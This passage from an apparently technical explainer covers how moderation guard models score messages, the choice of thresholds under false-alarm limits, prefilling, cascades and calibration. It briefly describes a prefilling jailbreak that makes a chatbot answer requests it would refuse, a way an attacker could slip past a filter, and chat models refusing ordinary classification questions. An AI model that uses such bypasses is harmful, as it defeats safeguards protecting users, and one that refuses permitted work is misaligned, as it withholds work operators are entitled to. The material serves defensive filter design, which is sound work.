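These ties hardly affect the correlation, because it covers all 2,000 messages. If the two scores otherwise ranked every message identically, tying those 415 would lower the correlation from 1 to only about 0.996. But recall at 1% FPR depends almost entirely on how those 415 messages are ordered.

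Rounding the token scores to the same few values and checking whether recall drops as far would test this explanation directly. Part of the gap may also come from the prompt, which defined the number as confidence in the classification but included an example that paired "Unsafe" with a confidence of 15. A model with so little confidence in "unsafe" should have answered "safe".

The probabilities a model writes can also be accurate on average. Rafe and Das asked two leading general-purpose models for written probabilities on 400 of the crash reports and compared them with human labels. Only one model's probabilities were well calibrated without correction. However, calibration is a different test from recall at 1% FPR, and both models could reason before answering.

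### The smallest number a score can take

Rounding also limits how well a score can work as a probability. In 2.4 million answers, Jev returned only whole hundredths from 0.01 to 1.00. Rafe and Das proved that a model with such outputs can't be calibrated for rare events.

Let δ be the smallest positive value the model can return, w₀ the share of cases in which it returns exactly zero, and ρ the true share of positive cases. Every answer other than zero is at least δ, so the average answer is at least δ(1 − w₀). The average answer of a calibrated model equals ρ. If ρ is smaller than δ(1 − w₀), calibration is therefore impossible, and the expected calibration error (the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies) is at least

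δ(1 − w₀) − ρ

The result follows from arithmetic and applies to any classifier. In the OpenAI traffic that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% of prompts involved self-harm. At that rate, about 40 out of 100,000 prompts would involve self-harm, but a model that never returned a score below 0.01 would predict at least 1,000. To be calibrated, a model that rounds to hundredths would have to return exactly zero for at least 96% of the prompts.

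Better ranking can't remove this limit, which also applies to a good token score if the software saves it to two decimal places with a minimum of 0.01. The effect was large in the crash reports, where 80% of the average predicted probability that a report mentioned pregnancy came from reports given the minimum value of 0.01.

### Evidence from models that grade text

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether the grade a judge model writes or the expected value of its grades better predicts human preferences. They used 2,985 pairs of answers from the RewardBench benchmark and 1,132 from MT-Bench, keeping only the MT-Bench pairs on which the human raters were unanimous. In the simplest setup, the judge grades each answer separately from 1 to 9. The researchers call the most likely grade the mode and the expected value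 the mean.

They used four judges and three ways of posing the question, each with and without a written explanation before the judgement. They tested each combination on five groups of pairs, for a total of 120 comparisons. The mean was more accurate in 92 of them. Many of the comparisons share models and test pairs, so this is weaker evidence than 92 wins in 120 independent tests.

When the models graded each response separately and gave no explanation, using the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains were smaller on the benchmark's safety pairs, which are the closest to a guard model's task. Accuracy there rose from 88.5% to 89.7% for GPT-4o and from 78.2% to 80.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

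Nearly all of the overall gain came from breaking ties. Llama's most likely grade was the same for both answers in 35% of pairs, and in those pairs choosing by the mean was right 69% of the time. A tie counts as half a correct answer, so breaking ties accounts for 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or about 6.7 percentage points, of the 7.1-point gain. When the most likely grades differed, the mode and the mean were about equally accurate. For a guard model, this suggests that the score mostly helps distinguish between messages that get the same verdict.

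A finer scale didn't eliminate ties. When the judges graded from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely grades still tied in 20% of pairs, slightly more often than the 17% on the 9-point scale. Llama's ties dropped only to 24%. If models keep giving the same few numbers on a 99-point scale, stated confidence on a scale of 0 to 100 is likely to be coarse too.

The mean was also more useful when the judge gave no explanation first. When the four judges graded responses separately on RewardBench, removing the explanation raised the mean's accuracy by an average of 6.5 points and the mode's by 1.4. After an explanation, a judge puts most of its probability on one grade, so the mean is close to the mode. With grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's grades was 0.039 with an explanation and 0.103 without.

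Some tasks still need the explanation. Wang and colleagues asked Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging, to compare two answers directly and choose the better one. Removing the explanation cut the accuracy of the mean on MT-Bench from 75.4% to 33.4%.

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for rating the quality of summaries, dialogue, reasoning and translations. It calls the most likely grade a hard score and the expected value a soft score. In tests with six small judges and five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, the soft score had the higher Spearman correlation with human ratings in most runs, although the best scale varied with the judge and the dataset.

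That count excludes runs in which either score was the same for every item, because a rank correlation is then undefined. Excluding them probably makes the hard score look better than it is, since a judge can easily write "4" for every item while its probabilities still vary.

JudgeMoE is a small model that combines the outputs of several judges. To test how much the probabilities help, Liu and colleagues trained versions of it on less information. The average correlation with human ratings was 0.263 with only hard scores (the written grades), 0.310 with only soft scores (the expected values), and 0.367 with both, which suggests that the written grade carries some information that the expected value loses. Adding summaries of the probabilities, such as how spread out they were, raised the correlation to 0.378, but an increase that small could be due to chance. All of these correlations are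 fairly low, and none of the tasks was safety moderation.

### When the API hides the logits

An operator who runs an open-weight guard model can read every logit. With a commercial API, access depends on the model and the provider. Wang and colleagues could calculate a mean for GPT-4o because they had its token probabilities. Rafe and Das asked two models from different vendors to write out probabilities, and had no token probabilities for either. They ran both models through an agent program, so the token probabilities might be available another way. Before building a filter around the score, an operator should send a test request to the exact model version and check that it returns log-probabilities.

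If they don't, the operator can sample the verdict k times and use the share of "unsafe" verdicts as the score. This gives only k + 1 possible scores. Ten runs can produce 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If the model's probability of writing "unsafe" is p, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/k)

At p = 0.55, the standard error of the estimated probability is 0.16 with ten runs and 0.05 with a hundred, so ten runs can't reliably distinguish a probability of 0.55 from one of 0.7.

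The error is smaller when p is close to 1, but so are the differences that matter for a strict threshold. Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.98 for one message and 0.999 for another (margins of 3.9 and 6.9). If each message is run 20 times, all 20 verdicts will be "unsafe" 67% of the time for the first message and 98% of the time for the second. Both usually score exactly 1, so repeated sampling produces ties at the top of the scale, much as stated confidence does.

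The runs also have to sample at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of zero, every run should return the same verdict, and a filter that removes unlikely tokens can stop "safe" from ever appearing. Twenty runs require processing the prompt twenty times, unless the provider can reuse that work or return several samples from one request.

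## Does the answer token match the verdict the model would write?

The logits at one position show how the model would begin its answer, which may differ from its conclusion. Suppose an operator asks a general chat model to label a message "safe" or "unsafe", and the model would have written "I can't assess this message because it describes a crime." That answer begins with the token "I" and gives neither label, but the software still returns a margin between the "safe" and "unsafe" logits.

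### Evidence from multiple-choice tests

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens when six chat models answer multiple-choice questions. They recorded two answers to each question. The first-token answer was the option letter with the highest probability at the first position. The text answer was the option the model chose in its full written reply, which a separately trained classifier extracted. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the two differ.

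The table shows percentages for MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The prompt included an instruction to answer with only a single letter.

| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |

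The smallest Llama model gave different answers to more than half of the questions, but its accuracy fell by only 6.1 points. The other changes either replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled each other out. An operator who compared only overall accuracy would miss most of the disagreement.

Refusals caused many of the mismatches. Llama 2 7B Chat refused about half of a set of survey questions on public issues. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it also refused all 895 MMLU questions on moral scenarios. The first-token method still recorded an answer to each one. A chat model trained to avoid sensitive topics may also refuse to classify the messages that a safety filter most needs to catch.

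Examples in the prompt can also shift the first token. When Wang, Ma and colleagues included a sample question that ended in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's first-token answer was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when they instead told the model to start with a letter. Its text answers were spread more evenly. A moderation prompt whose only example ends in "unsafe" could similarly raise the margin for every message.

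Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether first-token answers or text answers were more stable when they added typos, swapped words or reordered the options. They measured the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if a model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two. When they reordered the options, the entropy was 1.04 for Llama 2 7B's first-token answers and 0.68 for its text answers. For Mistral 7B, which had the lowest mismatch rate of the models they tested, it was 0.52 for both.

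Some of the instability came from reading the wrong position. Llama 2 models start their replies with a space token, and Google's Gemma 7B usually starts with "Answer:". Reading a later position made the first-token method slightly more stable, but still less stable than the text answers.

### Guard models trained to begin with a label

The models in these tests were general chat models, whose training rewarded conversational replies. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes standard guard models as trained to predict the verdict token directly from the conversation. If such a model puts "unsafe" first and the parser reads only that word, the first token is the verdict, whatever the model writes afterwards. The remaining risk is that a third token has a higher logit than both answer tokens.

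Training can make that rare. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) cites a T5 model, trained to answer questions, that wrote one of the allowed options 99.4% of the time on a science test. Guard models probably come close to this on ordinary messages. But moderation traffic is more varied than a science test, and includes unfamiliar languages and prompts written to confuse the model.

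The multiple-choice results apply more directly to scores from general models, such as RJScore and SelfGrader. SelfGrader's instructions and example grades probably make a number the most likely first token. But the score leaves out all other tokens, so it doesn't show whether this is true.

An operator can measure the mismatch rate by comparing the sign of the margin with the parsed verdict on about a thousand messages, separately counting answers without a readable verdict.

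### Supplying the start of the answer

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways the first token can mislead. In misalignment, the most likely first token isn't a label, like the "I" in "I believe the answer is A". In misinterpretation, the first token looks like a label but is part of an ordinary sentence, like the first "A" in "A possible answer could be C".

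A guard model could fail in the same two ways. Suppose the prompt is "Is this message safe? Answer Yes or No." A reply that begins "This message" is misaligned. A reply of "No problems with this message" begins with the token for "not safe" but means that the message is safe. The second failure is harder to detect, because the answer token can have a probability close to 1.

Cappelletti and colleagues addressed this problem by prefilling, which means adding a few words after the marker that opens the reply in a chat model's prompt. The model then continues as if it had written those words itself. They added "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the logits for the next token. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) used a similar method on reasoning models, supplying an empty block of reasoning so that the next token would belong to the reply.

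The table shows the effect on MMLU. A first token is valid if the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is an option letter. Accuracy is calculated from the option letters alone, even if the model would have written something else.

| Model | Valid first tokens, without → with prefilling | Accuracy, without → with prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% → 99.3% | 63.1% → 68.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% → 97.0% | 68.9% → 69.1% |
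| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% → 99.2% | 33.9% → 72.1% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% → 41.2% | 76.4% → 79.7% |

Without prefilling, Gemma-2-9B always began its answer with "The", so its first token was never valid. It also ranked the option letters poorly at that position, and prefilling more than doubled its accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B rarely began with a letter either, but it ranked the letters almost as well without prefilling as with it. So a score can be useful even when the model would have started with another word, but the operator can't assume this without testing.

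Prefilling also seems to reduce misinterpretation. Cappelletti and colleagues counted how many different tokens followed a valid letter and divided by the share of valid first tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, this ratio fell from 4.38 to 0.05. Part of the drop comes from the share of valid first tokens, which rose about tenfold, but the number of different continuations also fell about eightfold. A letter that is nearly always followed by the same token, such as a full stop, is probably an answer and not the start of a sentence.

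Telling the model to answer only with one of the options was less reliable than prefilling. It raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on MMLU to 70.2%, almost as high as prefilling did. But on a set of easy science questions, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 90.2% to 78.7%, while prefilling raised it to 94.7%.

Prefilling sometimes made results worse. Ministral-8B's share of valid first tokens on questions about social situations fell from 94.3% to 71.5%. Gemma-7B's accuracy on a test of moral choices fell from 77.5% to 64.3%, though it averaged 70.4% over ten phrasings of the prefilled text. None of the fourteen benchmarks covered moderation, so an operator should compare a few phrasings on labelled messages.

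The wording also affects which tokens are likely to follow. After "The message is", a model might put much of its probability on "not", as in "not safe", or on "a", as in "a request for medical advice". Such continuations are less likely after "Verdict:". After changing the wording, the operator has to check the token identifiers again.

Prefilling was originally an attack. Someone who can make a chatbot's reply begin with "Sure! Here's the answer:" can sometimes get it to answer a request it would have refused. An operator who prefills a verdict overrides refusals in the same way, which is useful when the model would otherwise decline to classify a harmful message. But the software can then no longer detect that the model would have refused.

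### Answer-token mass

Suppose a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.30, "safe" 0.10, and all other tokens together 0.60. The margin is log(0.30/0.10) = 1.10 and the two-token probability is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 flags the message. If the model gives "unsafe" 0.75 and "safe" 0.25 for a second message, that message gets the same score.

If the token "I" has probability 0.45 for the first message, greedy decoding starts with "I" and may continue with a refusal. A parser that requires a verdict would then report an error. The margin doesn't show this error because its calculation discards the 0.60 probability on other tokens. With α = 0.05, ShieldGemma's smoothing term only lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.70.

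The operator can detect the problem by recording the answer-token mass, the total probability of the permitted answers:

M = p_unsafe + p_safe

M is 0.40 for the first message and 1 for the second. The two log-probabilities are enough to calculate it, but the two raw logits aren't, because M depends on the sum over the whole vocabulary. An operator who has stored the log-probabilities can calculate M for old messages too.

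Wiegreffe and colleagues used the same quantity for multiple-choice questions. They worked out that if the missing probability is smaller than the gap between the two most likely answers, it can't change which answer wins, even if all of it belongs to the runner-up. In the example, the missing 0.60 is larger than the gap of 0.20, so "safe" would win if more than 0.40 of the missing probability belonged to replies that end in "safe".

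With only two answers, when "unsafe" leads, their condition is that the missing probability, 1 − p_unsafe − p_safe, is smaller than the gap, p_unsafe − p_safe. This is true exactly when p_unsafe is above 0.5. The same reasoning works for any threshold t. If every other opening eventually led to one of the two verdicts, the total probability of "unsafe" would lie between p_unsafe and 1 − p_safe, which are 0.30 and 0.90 here. The decision to flag is secure if p_unsafe is at least t, and the decision to pass is secure if 1 − p_safe is below t. At a threshold of 0.5, neither decision is secure for this message.

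This range is valid only if the answer tokens mean what they seem to mean. Some of the missing probability may be on other spellings, such as "Unsafe". The software can add the probabilities of those spellings to the totals, as Granite Guardian does.

High mass on the answer options doesn't mean the verdict is correct. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that listing the options in the prompt greatly increased their mass but lowered accuracy for some models trained only to predict the next token. Conversely, Llama-3.1-8B's letters could be ranked fairly well without prefilling, even when another token was more likely. Low mass is a reason to check a message again, but it is weak evidence of whether the message is harmful.

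The operator can set a minimum for M, say 0.9, and send messages below it to a fallback. The fallback could be to parse the model's full written answer, retry with a prefilled verdict, or pass the message to another classifier or a human reviewer. If 2% of messages fall below the minimum and the fallback generates 100 tokens for each, the average message takes about three forward passes instead of one, not counting any savings from reusing the prompt. Allowing messages below the minimum through by default would be risky, because an attacker could get past the filter by making the model start with anything other than a verdict.

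Operators should set the minimum for M using their own traffic. A sudden fall in M across all messages suggests a software fault, such as a changed prompt template or logits read from the wrong position. A fall on only some messages suggests that their content is causing refusals or confusing the model.

Commercial APIs may allow only an approximate check. *Do Stop Me Now* obtained log-probabilities for just the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. If both answers are in that list, M is exact. If one is missing, the operator can place M within a narrow range. If both are missing, 20 other tokens are at least as likely as either answer, so each answer has a probability of at most 0.05 and M is at most 0.10. The operator can send such messages to the fallback.

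### Adding a third answer

When neither permitted answer fits, the prompt can offer a third. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) scored how well chatbot responses followed each of 100 safety rules. They first asked Llama3-70B-Instruct to write a number between 0 and 1, but it mostly returned 0, 0.5 or 1. They then asked it whether the response followed the rule and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

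These probabilities were unstable when the rule had nothing to do with the conversation, such as a rule about animal protection applied to a conversation about cybercrime. Li and colleagues therefore added "Irrelevant" as a third choice and used

score = P(Yes) − P(No)

which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the model gives "Yes" 0.05, "No" 0.02 and "Irrelevant" 0.93. Comparing only "Yes" and "No" would give "Yes" a share of 0.71, which looks like moderate support. The difference is 0.03, close to zero.

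Li and colleagues report that adding the third choice greatly reduced both P(Yes) and P(No) for irrelevant rules. They didn't report how their final model would have performed without the third choice, so its effect on the end result is unknown. They used the scores to find the rules on which two responses differed most, so they needed irrelevant rules to score near zero.

If a filter scores messages by P(unsafe) − P(safe), a message that the model considers irrelevant to the policy scores about 0, while a clearly safe one scores about −1. An operator who lowered the threshold to −0.1 would therefore start flagging irrelevant messages. A message with a probability of 0.48 for each of safe and unsafe also scores 0, even though it may need a human reviewer. Storing the probabilities of safe, unsafe and irrelevant lets the operator distinguish these cases.

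Adding a third answer can also change how the model chooses between the first two. Wang, Hu and colleagues added "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know" to multiple-choice questions. This changed up to nearly 70% of first-token answers in the Llama 2 and Gemma models. No more than 14.2% of any model's answers went to the new options, so in the worst case most changes were between the original options. About a quarter of Mistral 7B's answers changed, whether read from the first token or the text. An operator who adds "Irrelevant" to a working prompt should treat the result as a new classifier and test it again on labelled messages.

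## How is a threshold chosen?

An operator can choose a threshold by limiting how many harmless messages the filter may flag, or by assigning a weight to each kind of error. The first method needs only a score that ranks messages well, while the second needs either calibrated probabilities or labelled messages on which to add up the weighted errors.

### Thresholds without calibrated probabilities

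Let g be a strictly increasing function, meaning that a larger input always gives a larger output. Then a margin m is at or above a threshold t exactly when g(m) is at or above g(t). Thresholding g(m) at g(t) therefore flags the same messages as thresholding m at t, with the same recall and FPR. The ROC curve consists of these pairs of rates, so applying g to the margin doesn't change it.

Halving every margin, adding 3 to it or converting it to a two-token probability keeps messages in the same order. A guard model can therefore make a good filter even if only 60% of the messages it scores at 0.9 are harmful, as long as harmful messages tend to score higher than harmless ones.

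### A limit on false alarms

Suppose the operator wants to flag at most 0.1% of harmless messages.

1. Collect about 10,000 messages from the deployment that the guard model did not see in training, and score them with the same software that will run the filter.
2. Sort them by score and have reviewers read from the top down, removing any harmful ones, until they have found eleven harmless messages. They can skip the rest, which don't affect the threshold.
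3. The budget is 0.1% of 10,000, or ten false alarms. Put the threshold just above the eleventh-highest harmless score.
4. Measure recall at that threshold on a separate set of harmful messages.

Ties from rounding can make it impossible to use the whole budget. If seven harmless messages have margins above 3.125 and the next seven all have a margin of exactly 3.125, the threshold has to be set just above 3.125, which uses only seven of the ten allowed false alarms.

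The operator should count false alarms at the exact threshold the filter will use. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) rechecked reported error rates for filters that guard AI agents by measuring text similarity. The original code had estimated the false-positive rate (FPR) by interpolating between neighbouring points on the ROC curve. For a classifier that applies a single threshold of 0.5 to one similarity measure, interpolation gave an FPR of 50.0%, while direct counting gave 1.5% (23 false alarms in 1,500 harmless items). Counting changed the FPR in 19 of 21 configurations.

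A strict limit on the false positive rate (FPR) can greatly reduce a classifier's recall. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 76.9% of harmful items on average and flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. Recall fell to 46.0% at an FPR of 5%, 32.2% at 3%, and 13.8% at 1%. These figures are probably optimistic for a live filter, because the threshold could differ between the nine test sets.

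The area under the ROC curve is a poor guide to recall at such strict settings. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) compared detectors of prompts that try to override a model's instructions, and found that the detectors that ranked prompts best overall were not always the best at a low FPR. An operator choosing between guard models should compare the models' recall at the FPR the filter must meet.

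### How many harmless messages are enough?

If the true FPR is 0.1%, the filter will flag about ten of 10,000 harmless messages, but the count will vary between samples with a standard deviation of about √10, or 3.2, which is a relative error of 32%. An operator who counts ten false alarms can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is between about 0.05% and 0.18%. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 100 false alarms, which at this rate means testing about 100,000 harmless messages.

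The true false positive rate (FPR) can also be above zero when a test finds no false alarms. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n harmless messages is (1 − f)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so 3/n is an upper bound on the rate with 95% confidence. A filter that flags none of 1,000 harmless messages could still have an FPR of 0.3%, three times the limit in the example.

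Another problem is that a threshold can meet an FPR limit in the sample used to choose it but exceed that limit on new data. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They simulated 1,000 datasets and chose a threshold on each one that kept the sample FPR to at most 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true FPR below 5%. When the sample FPR is as high as the limit allows, the true FPR will often be above the limit by chance.

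Tong and colleagues therefore allow fewer false alarms in the sample than the limit suggests. Let α be the limit on the FPR, n the number of harmless messages, and δ the risk of exceeding the limit that the operator will accept. The operator finds the largest number of false alarms c for which

Σ_{i=0}^{c} C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The left side is the chance that a filter with an FPR of exactly α would flag c or fewer of the n messages. The threshold then goes just above the harmless score in position c + 1.

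With 10,000 messages, a limit of 0.1% and a risk of 5%, c is 4. Allowing ten false positives, which is 0.1% of the sample, would leave a 58% chance of exceeding the limit. With 100,000 messages, 0.1% is 100 and c is 83, so the correction reduces recall less when the sample is larger.

The smallest usable sample has log δ / log(1 − α) harmless messages, rounded up. That is 59 for a limit of 5% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. At that size c is zero, so the threshold must be above every harmless score in the sample. *HNPclassifier* (2026), an R software package, applies the same approach to problems with several ordered classes, such as levels of severity.

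The guarantee assumes that the messages are independent and that future traffic resembles the sample. Ten near-identical messages from one user provide little more information than one message. Sampling across many users and several weeks helps, but it can't protect against later changes in traffic.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

Let C_FP be the cost of flagging a harmless message and C_FN the cost of letting a harmful one through. If a message has probability p of being harmful, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and passing it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

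p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. When only errors have costs, the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048. The matching margin is log(1/20), or about −3.0, so the filter would flag many messages that the model labels "safe".

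The margin of −3.0 is correct only if the two-token probability is calibrated. Suppose that only one in 2,000 of the messages with a two-token probability of 0.048 is harmful. The filter would flag each of these messages, with an expected loss of almost 1, even though passing it would have an expected loss of only 20/2,000, or 0.01. The probability also has to reflect the share of harmful messages in real traffic, so an operator has to correct it if the training data had a different share.

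Elkan observed that one common type of classifier gives probabilities that are too extreme but usually ranks examples correctly, and advised finding its threshold from data. An operator can find a threshold for raw margins the same way, by trying many on labelled messages and keeping the one whose errors do the least total harm.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a version of this method. Their probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic and 5 on missed attacks. In their test results, they also gave a weight of only 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, because they considered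 occasional errors there acceptable.

Giving false alarms ten times the weight of missed attacks can be reasonable, because weights on error rates have to account for how common each kind of message is as well as how bad each error is. If one message in 1,000 is harmful and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the FPR gets a weight of 0.999 × 1 and the miss rate gets 0.001 × 20, or 0.02. The FPR then has about 50 times the weight, so raising it from 0.1% to 1% would be worthwhile only if recall rose by more than 45 percentage points.

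### Precision when harm is rare

Suppose a filter has 60% recall and an FPR of 1%, and one message in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are harmful and the filter flags 60 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless messages, which is 999. Only 60 of the 1,059 flags (5.7%) are correct.

If π is the share of harmful messages, r the recall and f the FPR, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

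At the same recall, lowering the FPR to 0.1% would raise precision to about 38%, and reaching 50% would require an FPR of 0.06%. A precision of 5.7% may be acceptable if a flag only sends the message to another classifier, but it would be too low to justify suspending accounts.

Thresholds chosen on benchmarks can mislead for the same reason. Researchers often choose the threshold with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *ShieldGemma* reports this "optimal F1" on a Google test set in which about 41% of the examples are harmful. Suppose the best threshold on a half-harmful test set gives 80% recall and an FPR of 10%, and therefore a precision of 89% and an F1 of 0.84. In traffic with one harmful message in 1,000, the same threshold has a precision of 0.8%.

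### Two thresholds and a stronger check

An operator can use two thresholds instead of one. The filter passes messages that score below the lower threshold, blocks those at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to a stronger but more expensive check, such as a larger model or a human reviewer.

The table shows invented results for 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful.

| Score | Harmful | Harmless | Action |
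|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lower threshold | 5 | 94,905 | Pass |
| Between the thresholds | 55 | 4,990 | Send to the stronger check |
| At or above the upper threshold | 40 | 5 | Block |

Suppose the stronger check flags 44 of the 55 harmful messages and 50 of the 4,990 harmless ones. The whole system then catches 84 harmful messages and raises 55 false alarms, which gives a recall of 84%, an FPR of 0.055% and a precision of 60%. The stronger check handles only about 5% of the traffic.

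The lower threshold limits recall, because the five harmful messages that score below it never reach the second check. The operator can lower this threshold until the second check is running at full capacity. The upper threshold needs a strict limit on false alarms, because the filter blocks messages above it without a second check.

Kramár and colleagues tested this design with a probe as the first check and a Gemini model as the second. The simplest version sends every prompt that scores within a fixed distance of a single threshold to the second check. Trying every pair of thresholds on validation data is more flexible, because the range of scores sent to the second check can extend further on one side than the other. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked about 8% of prompts, the combined system had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the uncertainty ranges were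 wide.

### Thresholds in Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its chatbots from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To compare classifiers fairly, the researchers set each classifier's threshold to give a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Without a common refusal rate, a classifier could block more attacks just by refusing more requests overall.

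The refusal rate is the share of all conversations that are refused, harmful or not, so measuring it doesn't require labeled data. It is close to the FPR when almost all conversations are harmless.

Refusal rates on Anthropic's own traffic were below the 0.1% target. A classifier that judged each reply together with the user's message refused 0.038% of queries, and an older system with separate classifiers for messages and replies refused 0.073%. Anthropic could therefore have lowered the thresholds and probably blocked more attacks. Setting the thresholds on a sample of that traffic would have been more accurate.

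The researchers then put a classifier that uses less compute in front of the main one. They set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks written by hired testers, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second classifier. A 10% refusal rate would be unacceptable, but the first classifier can't refuse anything by itself. They set the second classifier's threshold to give a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat if it ran alone. Together, the two classifiers refused 0.036% of Anthropic's traffic.

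In the final system, a probe does the first check and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier. The software then adds 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the classifier's and compares the result with a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on live traffic in December 2025 and measured a refusal rate of 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the exchanges that reached the classifier.

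These filters score a reply repeatedly while the chatbot is writing it, and a single flag stops the reply, so the operator has to set the threshold using the highest score in each exchange. If a filter made 20 independent checks on each reply, each with an FPR of 0.1%, it would stop about 2% of harmless replies.

### When to set the threshold again

A threshold is valid only for the model whose scores the operator used to choose it. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide warns that the company plans to keep upgrading its moderation model, so custom policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time". A new model can rank messages better and still flag too many at the old threshold if its margins are higher for every message.

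Changing the prompt can have the same effect, since adding even one worked example can make an answer token more likely for every message. Editing the policy text changes what "unsafe" means, so some messages also need new labels. Running the model at a different numerical precision changes the logits slightly, which can matter when the limit on false alarms is strict. Suppose ten of 10,000 harmless messages score above the threshold and another 15 score less than 0.3 below it. If every score rises by 0.3, false alarms rise from 10 to 25, although 99.85% of the decisions on harmless messages stay the same.

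New kinds of traffic can cause larger errors, even with the same model and prompt. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged 1.12% of harmless short prompts but, at the same threshold, 82.14% of harmless prompts padded with code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. The probe adds up the highest values it finds anywhere in the prompt, so a longer prompt probably gives it more chances to produce a high score.

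*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security filter for language models, uses a check that can find such problems before launch. For each source of data, it finds the threshold that would give a 1% false positive rate, then measures how much these thresholds vary. If they vary widely, a single threshold will flag too much from some sources and too little from others.

An operator can keep the sample of harmless messages, score it again after every change, and choose a new threshold from the new scores. Between changes, the operator can watch the daily number of flags for signs of a shift in traffic. If a filter normally flags 50 messages a day, that number will vary by about seven from day to day by chance, so a day with 80 flags is a reason to take a fresh sample.

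## Is the score a probability, and can it be corrected?

The two-token probability lies between 0 and 1, but it may not match how often messages with that score are harmful. A guard model is calibrated if about 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. An operator needs calibration to set a threshold based on how bad each type of error is, or to tell reviewers how likely a flag is to be right, but not to limit the false-positive rate.

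### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The software first converts each score to a confidence, which is the probability of the verdict the model chose. A two-token probability of 0.9 means "unsafe" with a confidence of 0.9, and 0.1 means "safe" with a confidence of 0.9. The software then sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts. If bin b holds n_b of the N verdicts, then

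ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here is an invented example with 100 messages and three bins.

| Average confidence | Messages | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.09, or 9%. Accuracy is below confidence in every bin, so this model is overconfident. The ECE doesn't give the direction of the error, because it would be the same if accuracy were above confidence by the same amounts.

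Opposite errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin contains 50 "safe" verdicts that are all correct and 50 "unsafe" verdicts of which 40 are correct, all with a confidence of 0.9. Accuracy is 90%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero, even though messages with a 90% score are harmful only 80% of the time. An operator who wants to use the score as a probability of harm should therefore bin messages by their two-token probability of "unsafe" and compare that probability with the share of harmful messages in each bin.

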